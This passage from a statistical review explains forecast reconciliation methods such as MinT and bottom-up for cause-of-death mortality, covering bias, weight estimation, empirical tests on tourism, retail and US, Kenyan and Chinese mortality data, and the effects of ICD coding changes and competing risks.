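| Cause B | 40 | 83 |

The forecast of the total becomes much more accurate, but the typical error for cause B doubles. Forecasts can also be biased and still add up. If the forecasts of A and of the total are both 50 too high, there is no gap between the total and the sum of the causes, so MinT changes neither forecast.

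A forecaster who knew the size of the bias could put mean squared errors into W instead of variances. Then adjusting the total would close 91% of the gap, and the forecast for B would fall by only 11. The usual estimate of W leaves out the bias because it subtracts the average error before squaring.

The other remedy is to correct bias in the base forecasts before reconciling them. Spiliotis and colleagues describe two simple corrections, both calculated from the model's fit to past data. One adds the average past error to the forecast, and the other multiplies the forecast by the average ratio of actual to fitted values. On Australian tourism data, Panagiotelis and colleagues found that correcting bias and then reconciling was more accurate than doing either alone.

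For mortality, this correction probably helps less than one might expect. A random walk with drift takes its drift from the average yearly change, so its one-year errors in the time index average exactly zero over the fitting period and show no bias to correct. The bias grows with the horizon. In the example, the gap is 4 deaths per 100,000 after one year and 128 after 20. Detecting it would take errors from many long forecasts, and few countries have enough years of consistent data by cause.

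### Dropping the unbiasedness condition

Ben Taieb and Koo (2019), in *Regularized regression for hierarchical forecasting without unbiasedness conditions*, dropped the requirement that forecasts be unbiased and looked for the best trade-off between bias and variance. They start by regressing past outcomes for each bottom-level series on the past base forecasts for all the series. The coefficients form the matrix G, and S adds up the results as usual. If the forecast for cause B has always been too high, the regression can lower it, even when the base forecasts already add up.

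Wickramasuriya proved that with known averages and covariances, an unconstrained method of this kind has a lower expected squared error than MinT for every series. But G then has many more free values. For a total divided into 11 causes, the method must estimate 132 coefficients, while MinT's unbiasedness condition leaves only 11 free. Ben Taieb and Koo therefore add regularisation, which keeps the coefficients from becoming extreme. The regression also assumes that the series fluctuate around stable averages, which death rates don't do unless the forecaster first converts them to yearly changes. The distance theorem no longer applies, because the method may change forecasts that already add up.

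### The cost of estimating the weights

Mistakes in W that affect the gaps can eliminate the benefit of reconciliation. If a forecaster in the two-cause example swapped the error variances of A and B, reconciliation would raise the summed error variance from 2,600 to 3,031 instead of lowering it to 1,300.

*Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* also measures this effect on simulated and real data. The simulated hierarchy has 36 bottom-level series, six groups and a total, making 43 series in all. The bottom-level series fluctuate around stable averages, with errors that are never negatively correlated, and the test repeats each one-step forecast 1,000 times. The real data are monthly counts of nights that Australians spent away from home from 1998 to 2019, divided either by four purposes of travel or by seven states and territories. The first training period was 120 months,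 and the test moved forward one month at a time. The table shows the change in total mean squared error on new data, compared with the base forecasts. The unconstrained method here is a version of the regression without regularisation.

| Method | Simulation, 100 observations | Simulation, 500 observations | Tourism by purpose | Tourism by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | −4.6% | −7.4% | −6.0% | −2.0% |
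| Equal weights | −4.3% | −3.7% | −0.5% | −0.4% |
| Variance weights | −14.0% | −15.5% | −3.1% | −1.9% |
| MinT, sample covariance | −15.1% | −23.5% | −2.4% | +2.5% |
| MinT, shrinkage | −17.3% | −23.0% | −3.0% | −0.9% |
| Unconstrained | +9.2% | −31.0% | −6.4% | +5.9% |

Equal weights reduced the total error in every column, as the distance theorem guarantees, but only slightly. They also raised the error for the small "other" category of travel by 21%.

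The last column is the most discouraging for MinT because W had only 36 values to estimate, for eight series, and there were at least 120 months of data. MinT with the sample covariance matrix still made the forecasts worse, for the total and for all seven states and territories. On the data used to estimate the weights, its error was 3.7% below that of the base forecasts, and the unconstrained method's error was 8.9% below. In-sample comparisons of reconciliation methods are therefore close to worthless. Mortality forecasters with 45 annual observations and a dozen causes have less data and more values to estimate, although their errors may have a simpler structure than those of monthly tourism forecasts.

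### Reconciliation as forecast combination

Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping argued in 2021 that reconciliation should be understood as forecast combination, the averaging of direct and indirect forecasts described in the previous section. This view has the advantage of explaining why reconciliation works without assuming that the forecasts are unbiased. Averages tend to do well because different forecasts make different mistakes, and opposite biases partly cancel.

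For all causes in the example, the direct forecast is 757, the sum of the causes is 885 and the variance-weighted average is 801. If the outcome falls between 779 and 843, the average is closer than either of the others. If it falls outside that range, one of the two original forecasts is closest, but the average still has a smaller error than the other. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the causes or the total will keep to their trends can therefore use the average to avoid the larger error.

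Reconciliation does not protect against error when the forecast of the total and the sum of the cause-specific forecasts err in the same direction. In the test on English and Welsh men with data up to 1980, extrapolating total mortality was too pessimistic, and adding up straight-line forecasts by cause was even more so. A reconciled forecast of total mortality would probably have landed between the two, making it less accurate than the original extrapolation of the total. Both forecasts missed the fall in cardiovascular mortality, and no weighting of the two could have added it.

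### Tests on retail sales and tourism

Oliveira and Ramos compared methods on weekly sales at one large Portuguese supermarket from January 2012 to April 2015. Their hierarchy had 1,751 series, from the whole store down to 988 products that sold every week. They forecast up to 12 weeks ahead from 23 starting points, using both ARIMA and exponential smoothing models. For each series, they divided the mean squared error of the reconciled forecast by that of the base forecast, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all series. A value below 1 means that reconciliation reduced error on average.

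| Method | ARIMA, 1 week | ARIMA, 1–12 weeks | Smoothing, 1 week | Smoothing, 1–12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.006 | 1.012 | 1.013 | 1.012 |
| Top-down, forecast shares | 1.163 | 1.117 | 1.064 | 1.052 |
| Equal weights | 2.223 | 2.116 | 1.565 | 1.477 |
| Structural weights | 1.286 | 1.242 | 1.160 | 1.131 |
| Variance weights | 1.013 | 0.995 | 1.006 | 1.003 |
| MinT, shrinkage | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 1.011 |

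Equal weights more than doubled the typical relative error with ARIMA. This is consistent with the distance theorem because the geometric mean counts a single product as much as the whole store. Equal weights improved the store total by about 5%, but the adjustments that were small for the store were enormous for a brand of milk. Forecasts for a rare cause of death are open to the same problem.

MinT with shrinkage was the best method with ARIMA. It helped most at the top of the hierarchy, where it cut the error for the whole store by 26% one week ahead and by 14% over 12 weeks, and it made almost no difference for single products. In a ranking test, however, the ARIMA base forecasts ranked above MinT at one week, and MinT led only at longer horizons. With exponential smoothing, MinT was slightly worse than no reconciliation over the longer periods. The choice of forecasting model mattered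 at least as much as reconciliation. Over 12 weeks, the ARIMA base forecasts had 5.9% less error than the exponential smoothing ones, and reconciling the ARIMA forecasts reduced the error by another 3.4%.

Wickramasuriya and colleagues tested MinT on a larger version of the tourism data, with 76 regions grouped into zones and states. Nugteren and colleagues report that in this test, which used exponential smoothing, MinT was less accurate than the base forecasts for the national total. Their 2026 paper uses the same data up to 2016, with eight-year training windows and forecasts one to 12 months ahead.

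Besides penalising gaps, Nugteren and colleagues change the forecasting models in two ways. First, they estimate the models for related series together, pulling unusual parameter values towards those of their neighbours. This helps most when the series are short, reducing the RMSSE in simulations by 3.8% with ten observations per series but by only 0.2% with 50. Second, they give more weight to the level that matters most for a decision by counting its data several times when fitting the models.

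| Method | RMSSE, all series | RMSE, national total | RMSE, regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.865 | 1,817 | 41.1 |
| Separate models, then MinT | 0.869 | 1,782 | 41.3 |
| Related models | 0.858 | 1,806 | 40.8 |
| Related models, then MinT | 0.860 | 1,782 | 40.9 |
| Related models, stricter gap penalty | 0.858 | 1,884 | 40.7 |
| Same, with extra weight on the total | 0.857 | 1,764 | 40.7 |

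This time MinT improved the national total by about 2% but made the regions and the overall score slightly worse. These differences are small, and all the methods share the same underlying model. MinT changed the forecast intervals more. The separate models' 95% intervals for the national total contained 94.7% of outcomes before MinT and only 88.2% afterwards. For the related models, the share dropped from 94.3% to 79.5%.

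Putting extra weight on the total does not always reduce forecast error. In the simulations, where the models fitted the total less well than the bottom-level series, it raised the RMSE for the total from 12.50 with separate models to 12.94. Doubling the weight on the bottom level worked better. Total deaths are usually the most reliable count in mortality data, but that alone is not a reason to favour the total, because the past trend in a reliable count may not continue.

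## Tests of reconciled cause-of-death forecasts

Results from tourism and supermarket sales may not carry over to causes of death. Death rates have stronger trends, most records are annual, and forecasters often look decades ahead instead of weeks or months. Few researchers have checked reconciled cause-of-death forecasts against later deaths, and fewer still have compared them with the base forecasts. At least two teams have made that comparison for the United States. One reported that reconciliation improved forecasts for both the causes and the total. Another reconciled forecasts for 98 causes with the total and found that this changed the average error by only 0.03%.

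### Seven causes in the United States

*A forecast reconciliation approach to cause-of-death mortality modeling* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) used US death rates by age from 1970 to 2015 for seven causes: cancer, diabetes, influenza, mental disorders, kidney disease, vascular disease, and external causes such as accidents and violence. Three revisions of the ICD were in use over that period, so the researchers had to match old codes to new ones to build continuous series. They are a different group from Li, Chen and colleagues, who described reconciliation as forecast combination.

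The initial forecasts came from Lee-Carter models, and reconciliation combined the forecasts by cause with the forecast of aggregate mortality. The reconciled forecasts were more accurate at both levels, which is a stronger result than the distance theorem guarantees.

The small hierarchy also makes W easier to estimate. For any one age, W has only 36 distinct values for the eight series, and the record provides up to 45 one-year forecast errors for each series.

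Li and colleagues then grouped the causes with a clustering algorithm, Ward's method, which starts with every cause on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. They compared causes by their death rates at each age, after putting the rates on a common scale. With seven causes, merging until only the total remains creates five groups between the causes and the total. Each group becomes a series with its own base forecast.

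The extra series give the forecaster more indirect forecasts for each cause. Li and colleagues found that grouping causes with similar mortality patterns improved accuracy further, which they attributed to information in the combined experience of similar causes. They also used the reconciled forecasts to project mortality if certain causes were eliminated.

Death rates are noisy at ages with few deaths, so this clustering can put two causes in the same group partly because of chance variation among the young. Keeping all five groups would also raise the number of values in W from 36 to 91, with no more years of data to estimate them.

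### Ninety-eight causes, one year ahead

Two members of that team later tested the idea on a much finer classification. Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024), in *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, used monthly US death counts from January 1999 to December 2019, when a single revision of the ICD was in force. They worked with 98 causes, 21 official groups such as diseases of the heart, and the total. Because small counts are suppressed in the published data, they merged some causes so that no count was below ten.

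They forecast each series with exponential smoothing and reconciled the forecasts using MinT with shrinkage. The first models used 96 months of data and forecast the next 12 months. The researchers then added one month of data at a time, which gave 145 sets of forecasts. For each series, they divided the RMSE by the typical fitting-period error of a simple rule that repeats the count from the same month a year earlier. Each score below is the average of this ratio over the total and the 98 causes, leaving out the groups, which differ between hierarchies.

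| Forecasts | Average scaled error | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.7530 | |
| Reconciled, causes and total only | 0.7528 | −0.03% |
| Reconciled, with the 21 official groups | 0.7501 | −0.4% |
| Reconciled, with groups from the best of 12 clustering methods | 0.7496 | −0.5% |
| Reconciled 12 times, once per clustering method, then averaged | 0.7423 | −1.4% |
| Reconciled once, with the groups from all the methods together | 0.8091 | +7.5% |

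Making the forecasts for individual causes add up to the forecast total barely changed the average error. Adding groups of causes helped a little more, but even the best clustering method was not significantly better than using no groups. Averaging the forecasts from all 12 methods was significantly better than every alternative that Zhang and colleagues' table compares it with, including the official groups. The test provides less evidence than its 145 forecasts might suggest, because consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months and the test covers only 13 years.

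The worst result came from putting all the clustering methods' groups into one hierarchy. Six methods produced about 96 groups each and the other six about seven, so the combined hierarchy had roughly 600 groups, some of them probably duplicates. Zhang and colleagues suspect that W became too difficult to estimate. Averaging the 12 sets of forecasts uses the same groups without needing the covariances between all of them. It also keeps the forecasts coherent, because the average of forecasts that satisfy C ỹ = 0 satisfies it too.

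Forecasts of monthly deaths had little room for improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strength of trend was 0.76 for the mortality series and 0.16 for Australian tourism, and the mortality series also had much more regular seasonal patterns. Zhang and colleagues argue that groups help less when the detailed series already have clear patterns. On the tourism data, all 12 clustering methods had a lower average error than reconciliation without groups, and the difference was significant for ten of them.

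The one-year horizon matters even more for interpreting these results, because after one year the sum of the cause-specific forecasts has barely begun to diverge from the extrapolated total. A 12-month test shows whether reconciliation reduces short-run noise, but gives almost no evidence about what to do when long-run trends by cause contradict the trend in total mortality.

An improvement in the forecast of total deaths could also be hard to see in the average, because that forecast is only one of the 99 in the score. If reconciliation reduced the scaled error for total deaths by 0.02 and left the errors for the causes unchanged, the average would fall by 0.0002, which is the whole difference between the first two rows of the table. The average is informative for a health planner who needs forecasts for many separate causes, but a pension planner who needs only total deaths would need the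 error for that one series.

Zhang and colleagues report that using ARIMA models or simpler choices of W made little difference to their main conclusions. They did not correct the reconciled mortality forecasts that were negative, about 0.2% of the total, because enforcing non-negative forecasts would have made the calculations much slower.

### Whether similar causes belong together

Clustering may improve forecasts because it groups similar causes, or only because it adds series to the hierarchy and so provides more forecasts to average. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues kept the number and size of the groups but assigned causes to them at random, so that heart failure might share a group with asthma and Parkinson disease. They did this 100 times for each hierarchy they tested.

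The random groups did about as well as the sensible ones. The official classification was statistically indistinguishable from most of its shuffled versions, and three of them were significantly better. The best clustering method ranked near the middle among its shuffled versions. Even the average over all 12 clustering methods, the most accurate approach in the study, was better than only one of its 100 random counterparts.

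The algorithms might have failed to find the real groups, so Zhang and colleagues simulated 120 series belonging to six known groups, defined by their trends and seasonal patterns, and repeated the simulation 500 times. Reconciling the series with their total cut the average error by 23%, from 0.7764 to 0.5971. Adding groups reduced it only to about 0.596, and the true groups again ranked in the middle of 100 random groupings. Reconciliation without groups can therefore help a great deal when the base forecasts leave enough room for improvement, which the US mortality forecasts apparently did not.

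Exponential trends suggest why similarity matters so little. Suppose cause B consists of two diseases, B1 and B2, each killing 250 people per 100,000 today and rising by 1% a year. Extrapolating the two together gives 611 deaths per 100,000 after 20 years, exactly the sum of their separate forecasts, so this group adds no information. If B1 is grouped with cause A instead, their separate forecasts add up to 580, but extending the pair's past 20-year trend gives 504. The mixed group's forecast differs from the others, so it can change the average.

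A different forecast isn't necessarily more accurate. If A and B1 both keep to their trends, the forecast of 504 is 76 too low. Real data are also noisy, and adding up similar causes cancels some of the noise, which makes their shared trend easier to estimate. So similar and dissimilar groups can both help, for different reasons, and neither has an obvious advantage.

The number of groups may matter more. In four of the six comparisons that used the same inputs, methods that built a full tree of about 96 groups had lower errors on the mortality data than methods that built a single layer of about seven. Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging over several hierarchies instead of searching for the best one, and suggest that averaging over random groupings might also work.

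These results weaken Li and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of clustering, but they don't show that the benefit was absent. Li and colleagues used seven broad causes observed annually, while these results come from 98 causes observed monthly. With only seven causes, one extra group makes up a much larger part of the hierarchy, and the longer horizons of annual forecasts give trends more time to diverge. Shuffling the seven causes and repeating the annual test would check the explanation directly.

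### A joint model of the seven causes

More recent work on the same seven causes, for US men aged 1 and over, moves reconciliation into the fitting of the model. The usual Lee-Carter fit gives errors in log rates the same weight at every age, so the fitted rates can imply the wrong number of deaths. The remedy is to choose a(x), b(x) and k(t) for each cause so as to minimise

Σ [log m(x,t) − a(x) − b(x)k(t)]² + λ Σ [D(x,t) − D̂(x,t)]²

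Here D is the observed number of deaths and D̂ is the number implied by the fitted rates. The first sum is the ordinary Lee-Carter criterion. The second penalizes differences between D and D̂, with weight λ. The researchers tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that worked best.

The penalty made a large difference for kidney disease. The all-age death rate from kidney disease was rising, but an ordinary Lee-Carter fit produced a falling time index, and extrapolating that index would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. With the penalty, the index rose too.

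The researchers then grouped the causes and fitted the most similar ones first. They carried the remaining differences between observed and fitted deaths in past years into the penalty for the next cause in the group. Unlike MinT, the joint model uses no separate forecast of the total, so it is a form of bottom-up forecasting.

The seven time indices are also linked. The change in each index each year depends on the previous year's changes in related causes, as defined by the grouping. Another term pulls the indices back towards a stable long-run relationship when they drift from it. Statistical tests supported one such relationship, which restricts long-run forecasts only modestly because it leaves six independent trends.

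The model also lets the size of the yearly shocks vary over time and lets extreme shocks hit several causes at once. These features affect the central forecasts only indirectly, through the estimates of the other parameters.

The researchers fitted the model to data from 1970–2008 and scored it on 2009–2018, grouping the causes of death in three ways. They compared it with an ordinary Lee-Carter model of total mortality. They measured errors in the log of the total death rate and weighted all ages equally, from 1 to 85 and over.

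| Model | RMSE of log total rate | Change from Lee-Carter |
|---|---|---|
| Lee-Carter, fitted to the total | 0.1601 | |
| Joint model, causes grouped by age pattern and shape of trend | 0.1500 | −6% |
| Joint model, causes grouped by speed of change | 0.1483 | −7% |
| Joint model, rising causes separated from falling ones | 0.1459 | −9% |

The most accurate version puts diabetes, mental disorders and kidney disease in one group and the four declining causes in the other. The joint model also beat Lee-Carter when the researchers used data from 1980 onward, tested 15 years instead of ten, combined ages into five-year groups or used other error measures. The choice of grouping mattered less than the choice between a joint model and Lee-Carter. An error of 0.1459 on the log scale still means missing the death rate by around 16%.

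This is good evidence that information about causes can improve a forecast of their total, but it doesn't show that reconciliation caused the improvement. The joint model differs from the benchmark in at least four ways, any of which might be responsible: it uses data by cause, penalises errors in deaths, groups the causes and links their movements over time. Separating these effects would require at least three more forecasts for the same years. The first would sum ordinary Lee-Carter forecasts for the seven causes, the second would do the same with the penalty included, and the third would use MinT to reconcile the cause forecasts with the Lee-Carter forecast of the total.

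The choice of years may also have helped. Cardiovascular mortality began to fall more slowly and drug deaths rose, so extrapolating trends from before 2009 gave mortality forecasts that were too low for the following decade. Summing the forecasts for each cause usually gives a higher total, so even a simple sum of seven separate Lee-Carter forecasts might have beaten the benchmark in this period. It would probably have done worse if the decline in mortality had sped up.

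The "total" in this test is also only the sum of the seven causes, without a residual category. The result may not hold for deaths from all causes, because the residual could easily have a less stable trend than cancer or vascular disease.

### Short records in Kenya

Most cause-of-death forecasting uses data from rich countries with long records. *Hierarchical forecasting of causes of death with trend breaks in mortality modeling* (Bett, Kasozi and Ruturwa, 2025) uses only 20 years of World Health Organization data for Kenya, from 2000 to 2019. Kenya's deaths from HIV/AIDS peaked in 2000 and then fell, so a straight line fitted to the whole period could be badly misleading.

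The study divided mortality by two age groups (20 to 60 and over 60), two sexes and ten causes, which gives 40 bottom-level series. It searched each series for changes in trend and found them between 2007 and 2011. It then forecast three years ahead with a straight line, three automatic time-series methods and a machine-learning system that automatically tries and tunes many models.

Allowing for the breaks significantly reduced the mean absolute percentage error of every method except the straight line. The machine-learning system did best, with the lowest errors for seven of the causes. Bett and colleagues conclude that a short record need not produce poor forecasts, but a three-year test can support this only for short horizons. With three of the 20 years held back for testing, a break in 2011 would leave about six years of data to estimate the new trend.

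The study is less informative about reconciliation, because the improvement came from better base forecasts. Bottom-up forecasting leaves the forecasts for the causes unchanged, so adding them up does not affect their percentage errors.

The way Bett and colleagues built their hierarchy also makes its higher levels hard to interpret. They started with 131 causes, kept the nine largest and averaged the other 122 into a tenth category. They also averaged rates across causes, sexes and ages to get the upper levels. Death rates from different causes can be added, so the tenth category should be the sum of the remaining causes. Averaging made it the smallest of the ten, although those 122 causes together might account for a large share of deaths.

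*Cause-of-Death Mortality Modelling and Population Projection in Kenya* (Rotich, 2025) also uses ten causes, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, with a residual category for all other deaths. Rotich fitted several models to data for 1990 to 2017, separately for men and women, and reconciled the forecasts with top-down, bottom-up and MinT methods.

The main model fits a smooth surface to death rates by age and year, then limits how the rates can change in future. If a forecast rate falls faster than the forecaster considers plausible from past experience, the model adds a penalty and refits the surface, repeating this until the forecasts stay within the limits. The same rule keeps the age pattern plausible, for example by preventing large unexplained jumps between neighbouring ages. Rotich reports that these limits improved accuracy for causes with irregular trends. This improvement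 is again in the base forecasts, and it depends partly on the forecaster's judgement about which limits are reasonable.

Forecast accuracy is hard to test for Kenya because the data used are partly modelled. Rotich chose estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study because its methods are more transparent than those of the alternatives. But the study fills gaps in death records with statistical models and rescales deaths by cause to add up to the total. Rotich then had to use a smooth curve to divide the deaths in each age group among single years of age. A forecast can therefore score well by reproducing the smoothness of the estimates, without necessarily predicting deaths in Kenya any better.

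The model projects an average life expectancy of 73.3 years, compared with 70.0 in United Nations projections. This difference could matter for pensions and health spending, but only later data can show which figure is more accurate.

### Reconciliation without an accuracy test

Some researchers reconcile forecasts to make them consistent but do not test whether this makes them more accurate. In *Excess US Firearm Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lundstrom, Groth and colleagues (2023) estimated how many people would have died from firearms if pre-pandemic trends had continued. They fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing models to monthly deaths from January 1999 to March 2020, averaged the two forecasts with more weight on the less variable one, and reconciled the results with MinT.

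Lundstrom and colleagues forecast 73,196 firearm deaths from April 2020 to December 2021, but 83,966 people died. Most of the difference of 10,770 came from homicides, which were 34.1% above the forecast, while suicides were 2.6% above it. This difference is the effect they set out to measure, so it can't also be used to test the forecast's accuracy. They could have tested the method on an earlier period, for instance by fitting the models to data through 2017 and forecasting 2018 and 2019. They report no comparison between reconciled and unreconciled forecasts.

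The published figures also contain an instructive inconsistency. Lundstrom and colleagues divided deaths by intent (homicide, suicide and other) and by how urban the area was. Their results give one set of forecasts with intent at the higher level and another with type of area at the higher level. Each set adds up internally, apart from rounding, but the two sets disagree about the same deaths:

| Forecast deaths, April 2020 to December 2021 | Intent at the higher level | Area at the higher level |
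|---|---|---|
| Homicides, large central metropolitan areas | 12,001 | 11,897 |
| Homicides, large fringe metropolitan areas | 4,560 | 4,514 |
| Suicides, medium metropolitan areas | 9,708 | 9,777 |
| All categories added up | 73,196 | 73,264 |

The two trees' forecasts of homicides in large central metropolitan areas differ by 104, which changes the estimated excess from 37.2% to 38.4%. This doesn't affect the conclusion that homicides rose sharply, but it shows that forecasts can be coherent within each tree and still disagree between trees. A single crossed grouping of intent and area, with one summing matrix, would have produced one forecast for each combination.

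Li and Hanewald (2022), in *Analyzing Geographical Variation in Cause-of-Death Mortality for China*, used MinT to reconcile forecasts of Chinese death rates for 2020 to 2029, based on data for 2004 to 2019. Their hierarchy divided the population by region and by urban or rural area, with causes of death at the bottom. Before reconciliation, the forecasts for broader populations showed mortality improving over the decade, but many of the forecasts by cause did not. MinT combined the two, so the more optimistic forecasts at the higher levels influenced the forecasts for individual causes.

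Li and Hanewald justify the method with the theorem that MinT improves overall accuracy. But the theorem assumes unbiased base forecasts, and a consistent disagreement of this kind suggests that they are biased. MinT moves the forecasts by cause in the right direction if their trends are too pessimistic because the detailed data are noisy, but makes them worse if the higher-level forecasts are too optimistic because they extend a decline that is slowing.

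The short record, only 16 years, also makes the weights uncertain. Each age group has 64 series (nine causes in each of six areas, plus ten totals), with at most 15 one-year errors per series for estimating the weights. Holding back the last few years for a test would have left even less data. Deaths recorded since 2020 could be used to test the published forecasts, but the test would have to separate the effects of the pandemic from errors in the earlier trends.

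## Deaths that shift between causes

A death's underlying cause depends partly on how a doctor fills in the certificate and how a coder interprets it, whereas the person's sex and the month of death are usually clear. *About the United States Data on Causes of Death* (Barbieri, 2023) reports a 1995 estimate that the coding rules overrode the condition on the lowest line of US death certificates 30–40% of the time. A change in those rules, or in doctors' habits, moves deaths from one cause to another without changing the total.

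### What changed in 1999

The United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* by comparing how 1.85 million deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, were coded under each revision. For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio, the number of deaths assigned to it under the new revision divided by the number under the old one.

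| Cause | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer disease | 1.554 | Terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now count |
| Kidney disease | 1.232 | End-stage renal disease joined the category |
| Septicaemia | 1.195 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia |
| Stroke | 1.059 | Same |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | 1.048 | Same |
| Cancer | 1.007 | Gains and losses nearly cancel |
| Heart disease | 0.986 | Coders now ignore cardiac arrest if the certificate gives a better-defined cause |
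| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | Coders now attribute pneumonia to many more conditions |

Under the new rules, 30% fewer deaths were assigned to influenza and pneumonia, and almost all of the decrease was in pneumonia. If a stroke patient develops pneumonia and dies, the underlying cause under the new rules is stroke in many cases where it was pneumonia under the old ones. A cause can have a ratio near 1 even if deaths moved both into and out of it. Cancer, for example, gained deaths previously assigned to pneumonia and lost others to HIV.

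A forecaster who ignores the break treats it as part of the trend. With data from 1979 to 2019, a random walk with drift spreads the 30% drop over 40 yearly changes. This adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly decline in influenza and pneumonia mortality and lowers a 20-year forecast by 16%. For Alzheimer disease, the same mistake raises the 20-year forecast by 25%.

Doctors' certification habits changed at the same time. Under the old revision, coders filed "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia, and deaths in that category rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998 as more doctors used such terms. Because of this change, a ratio from one year can be badly wrong for another. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the Alzheimer ratio would have been at least 1.69 with deaths from 1998, and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 with deaths from 1999.

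### Rebuilding consistent series

Barbieri, Meslé and colleagues (2026), in *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space*, explain how they recode older deaths for the Human Cause-of-Death series. They first list which codes in the old and new revisions share medical content, then find the smallest groups of codes that cover the same diseases in both. A group might contain three old codes and four new ones. Within each group, they calculate the fraction of deaths under each old code that belongs under each new one. They use these fractions, called transition coefficients, to recode the earlier deaths.

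For the United States, Barbieri took the coefficients from the double-coded deaths of 1996, separately for six age groups, and applied them to every year from 1979 to 1998. The double-coded file lacks 45% of the possible ICD-9 codes and 56% of the ICD-10 codes. Most other countries have no detailed double coding, so researchers rely on medical content and on the continuity of the series.

To check the result, the researchers extend a smooth curve forward from the years before the revision and another backward from the years after it. If the curves differ significantly at the revision, the researchers look for a medical or statistical explanation and may adjust the coefficients. A real change in mortality in the same year as a revision is hard to tell apart from a coding change.

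The Human Mortality Database's cause-of-death series covers 18 countries. Its intermediate list now has 56 causes, down from 104 in an earlier version. According to *The Human Cause-of-Death Data series*, the consistent data run from 1979 to 2024 for the US but start only in 2001 for England and Wales.

Many forecasters use a simpler method. Alai and colleagues rescaled French death rates so that each cause's average over the first two years of a new revision equalled its average over the last two years of the old one. This removes the jump, but it also removes two years of real change. With three revisions between 1952 and 2008, a steadily declining cause loses about a tenth of its trend. Each cause also has its own ratio, so the rescaled causes no longer add up to the actual total of deaths. Transition coefficients preserve that total, so they are much better suited to reconciliation.

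WHO has published the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), but according to Barbieri and colleagues, no country had started using it for deaths by 2026. A 20-year forecast made today will probably span the switch to ICD-11 and the resulting break in the cause-of-death data.

### COVID-19

WHO added codes for COVID-19 in 2020. Because the disease is new, recoding older deaths cannot extend its data back in time, and the Lee-Carter model, which uses the logarithm of death rates, cannot handle years with no deaths. The few years of data from the pandemic and its aftermath also give little evidence of a long-run trend. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement or put COVID-19 in the residual category.

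Leaving COVID-19 out of the causes but not the total would lead to serious errors. Suppose today's total in the example of causes A and B included another 100 deaths per 100,000 from COVID-19. Extending the past trend of the total would then give 916 in 20 years instead of 757. The forecasts for A and B would still add up to 885, so reconciliation would raise them instead of lowering them.

### What shifts do to reconciliation

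If coders start moving deaths from cause A to cause B after the forecast date, both forecasts will be wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The gap between their sum and the forecast of the total doesn't change, so reconciliation cannot detect the error.

A shift within the fitting period does change the gap. Suppose a recent revision moved 100 deaths per 100,000 from A to B, so that today's recorded rates are 400 and 600 instead of 500 and 500. Extending each cause's recorded trend gives forecasts of 176 for A and 879 for B, so the gap grows from 128 to 298. With the error variances used earlier (900 for the total, 100 for A and 1,600 for B), the reconciled total rises from 801 to 860, even though the revision changed only how deaths were labelled.

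Even after a forecaster has repaired the trends, shifts affect the weights. Deaths that leave one cause and join another make the errors in the two causes negatively correlated. Equal, structural and variance weights all ignore this, because they set every covariance in W to zero. The table keeps the same variances and changes only the correlation between the errors of A and B:

| Correlation | All causes | Cause A | Cause B |
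|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 801 | 269 | 532 |
| −0.25 | 805 | 274 | 531 |
| −0.5 | 809 | 280 | 530 |

(The causes in the last row differ from their total by 1 because of rounding.)

The correlation would be −0.25 if all of A's error came from deaths moving one for one between A and B. Such errors don't affect the gap, so the gap contains no information about A, and A's forecast stays at 274.

At a correlation of −0.5, the forecast for cause A moves up. The covariance is −0.5 × 10 × 40, or −200, so when A turns out 10 lower than forecast, B turns out 20 higher on average. The gap suggests that the forecast for B is too high, and when it is, the forecast for A is usually too low. One-for-one shifts alone could not produce a correlation this strong with these variances, so some other influence would have to push the two causes in opposite directions.

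In this case, ignoring the correlation has little effect on the summed error variance. If the true correlation is −0.5, variance weights reduce that sum from 2,600 to 1,362, and the full matrix reduces it to 1,336. But variance weights raise the error variance of A from 100 to 111, while the full matrix lowers it to 95.

Large coding shifts cause bigger problems. Suppose the errors are otherwise uncorrelated, and past shifts between A and B add 1,000 to the error variance of each. With the correct covariance of −1,000, the shifts cancel out and the reconciled forecasts are still 801, 269 and 532. Weighting by variance alone makes both causes look unreliable and gives 782, 243 and 539. Shrinkage that reduces the covariance by 60% gives 787, 250 and 537, which removes only part of the difference. Correcting known coding breaks before estimating W is safer than relying on the covariances.

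Combining causes also helps when deaths often shift between them, because a shift within a group doesn't change the group's total. Some causes need this more than others. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, which presents a method for detecting abrupt coding changes, found that heart failure was highly sensitive to these changes and congenital heart disease was not sensitive at all.

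### Competing risks

Deaths from one cause can also rise because fewer people die of another. For example, someone who survives a heart attack can later die of cancer. Demographers call such causes competing risks.

Li and colleagues used their reconciled forecasts for seven US causes of death to project mortality if certain causes disappeared. In the example of A and B, the simplest calculation subtracts A's rate of 269 from the reconciled total of 801, leaving B's rate of 532. This assumes that B's death rate stays the same when A disappears. The number of deaths from B would still increase, because more people would be alive, but the rate per person-year would not.

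That assumption may be wrong in either direction. People saved from A may be frailer than average and so more likely to die of B. But if A disappears because people stop smoking, deaths from B may fall too. Reconciliation cannot show whether the assumption holds, because the forecasts are for a world in which both causes exist.

A group of very old people shows how wide the possibilities are. Suppose that in one year 10% die of A, 10% die of B and 80% survive. The table shows what would happen without A, under four assumptions about the people it would have killed:

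| Assumption | Die of B | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| All of them die of B within the year | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Multinomial model | 11.1% | 88.9% |
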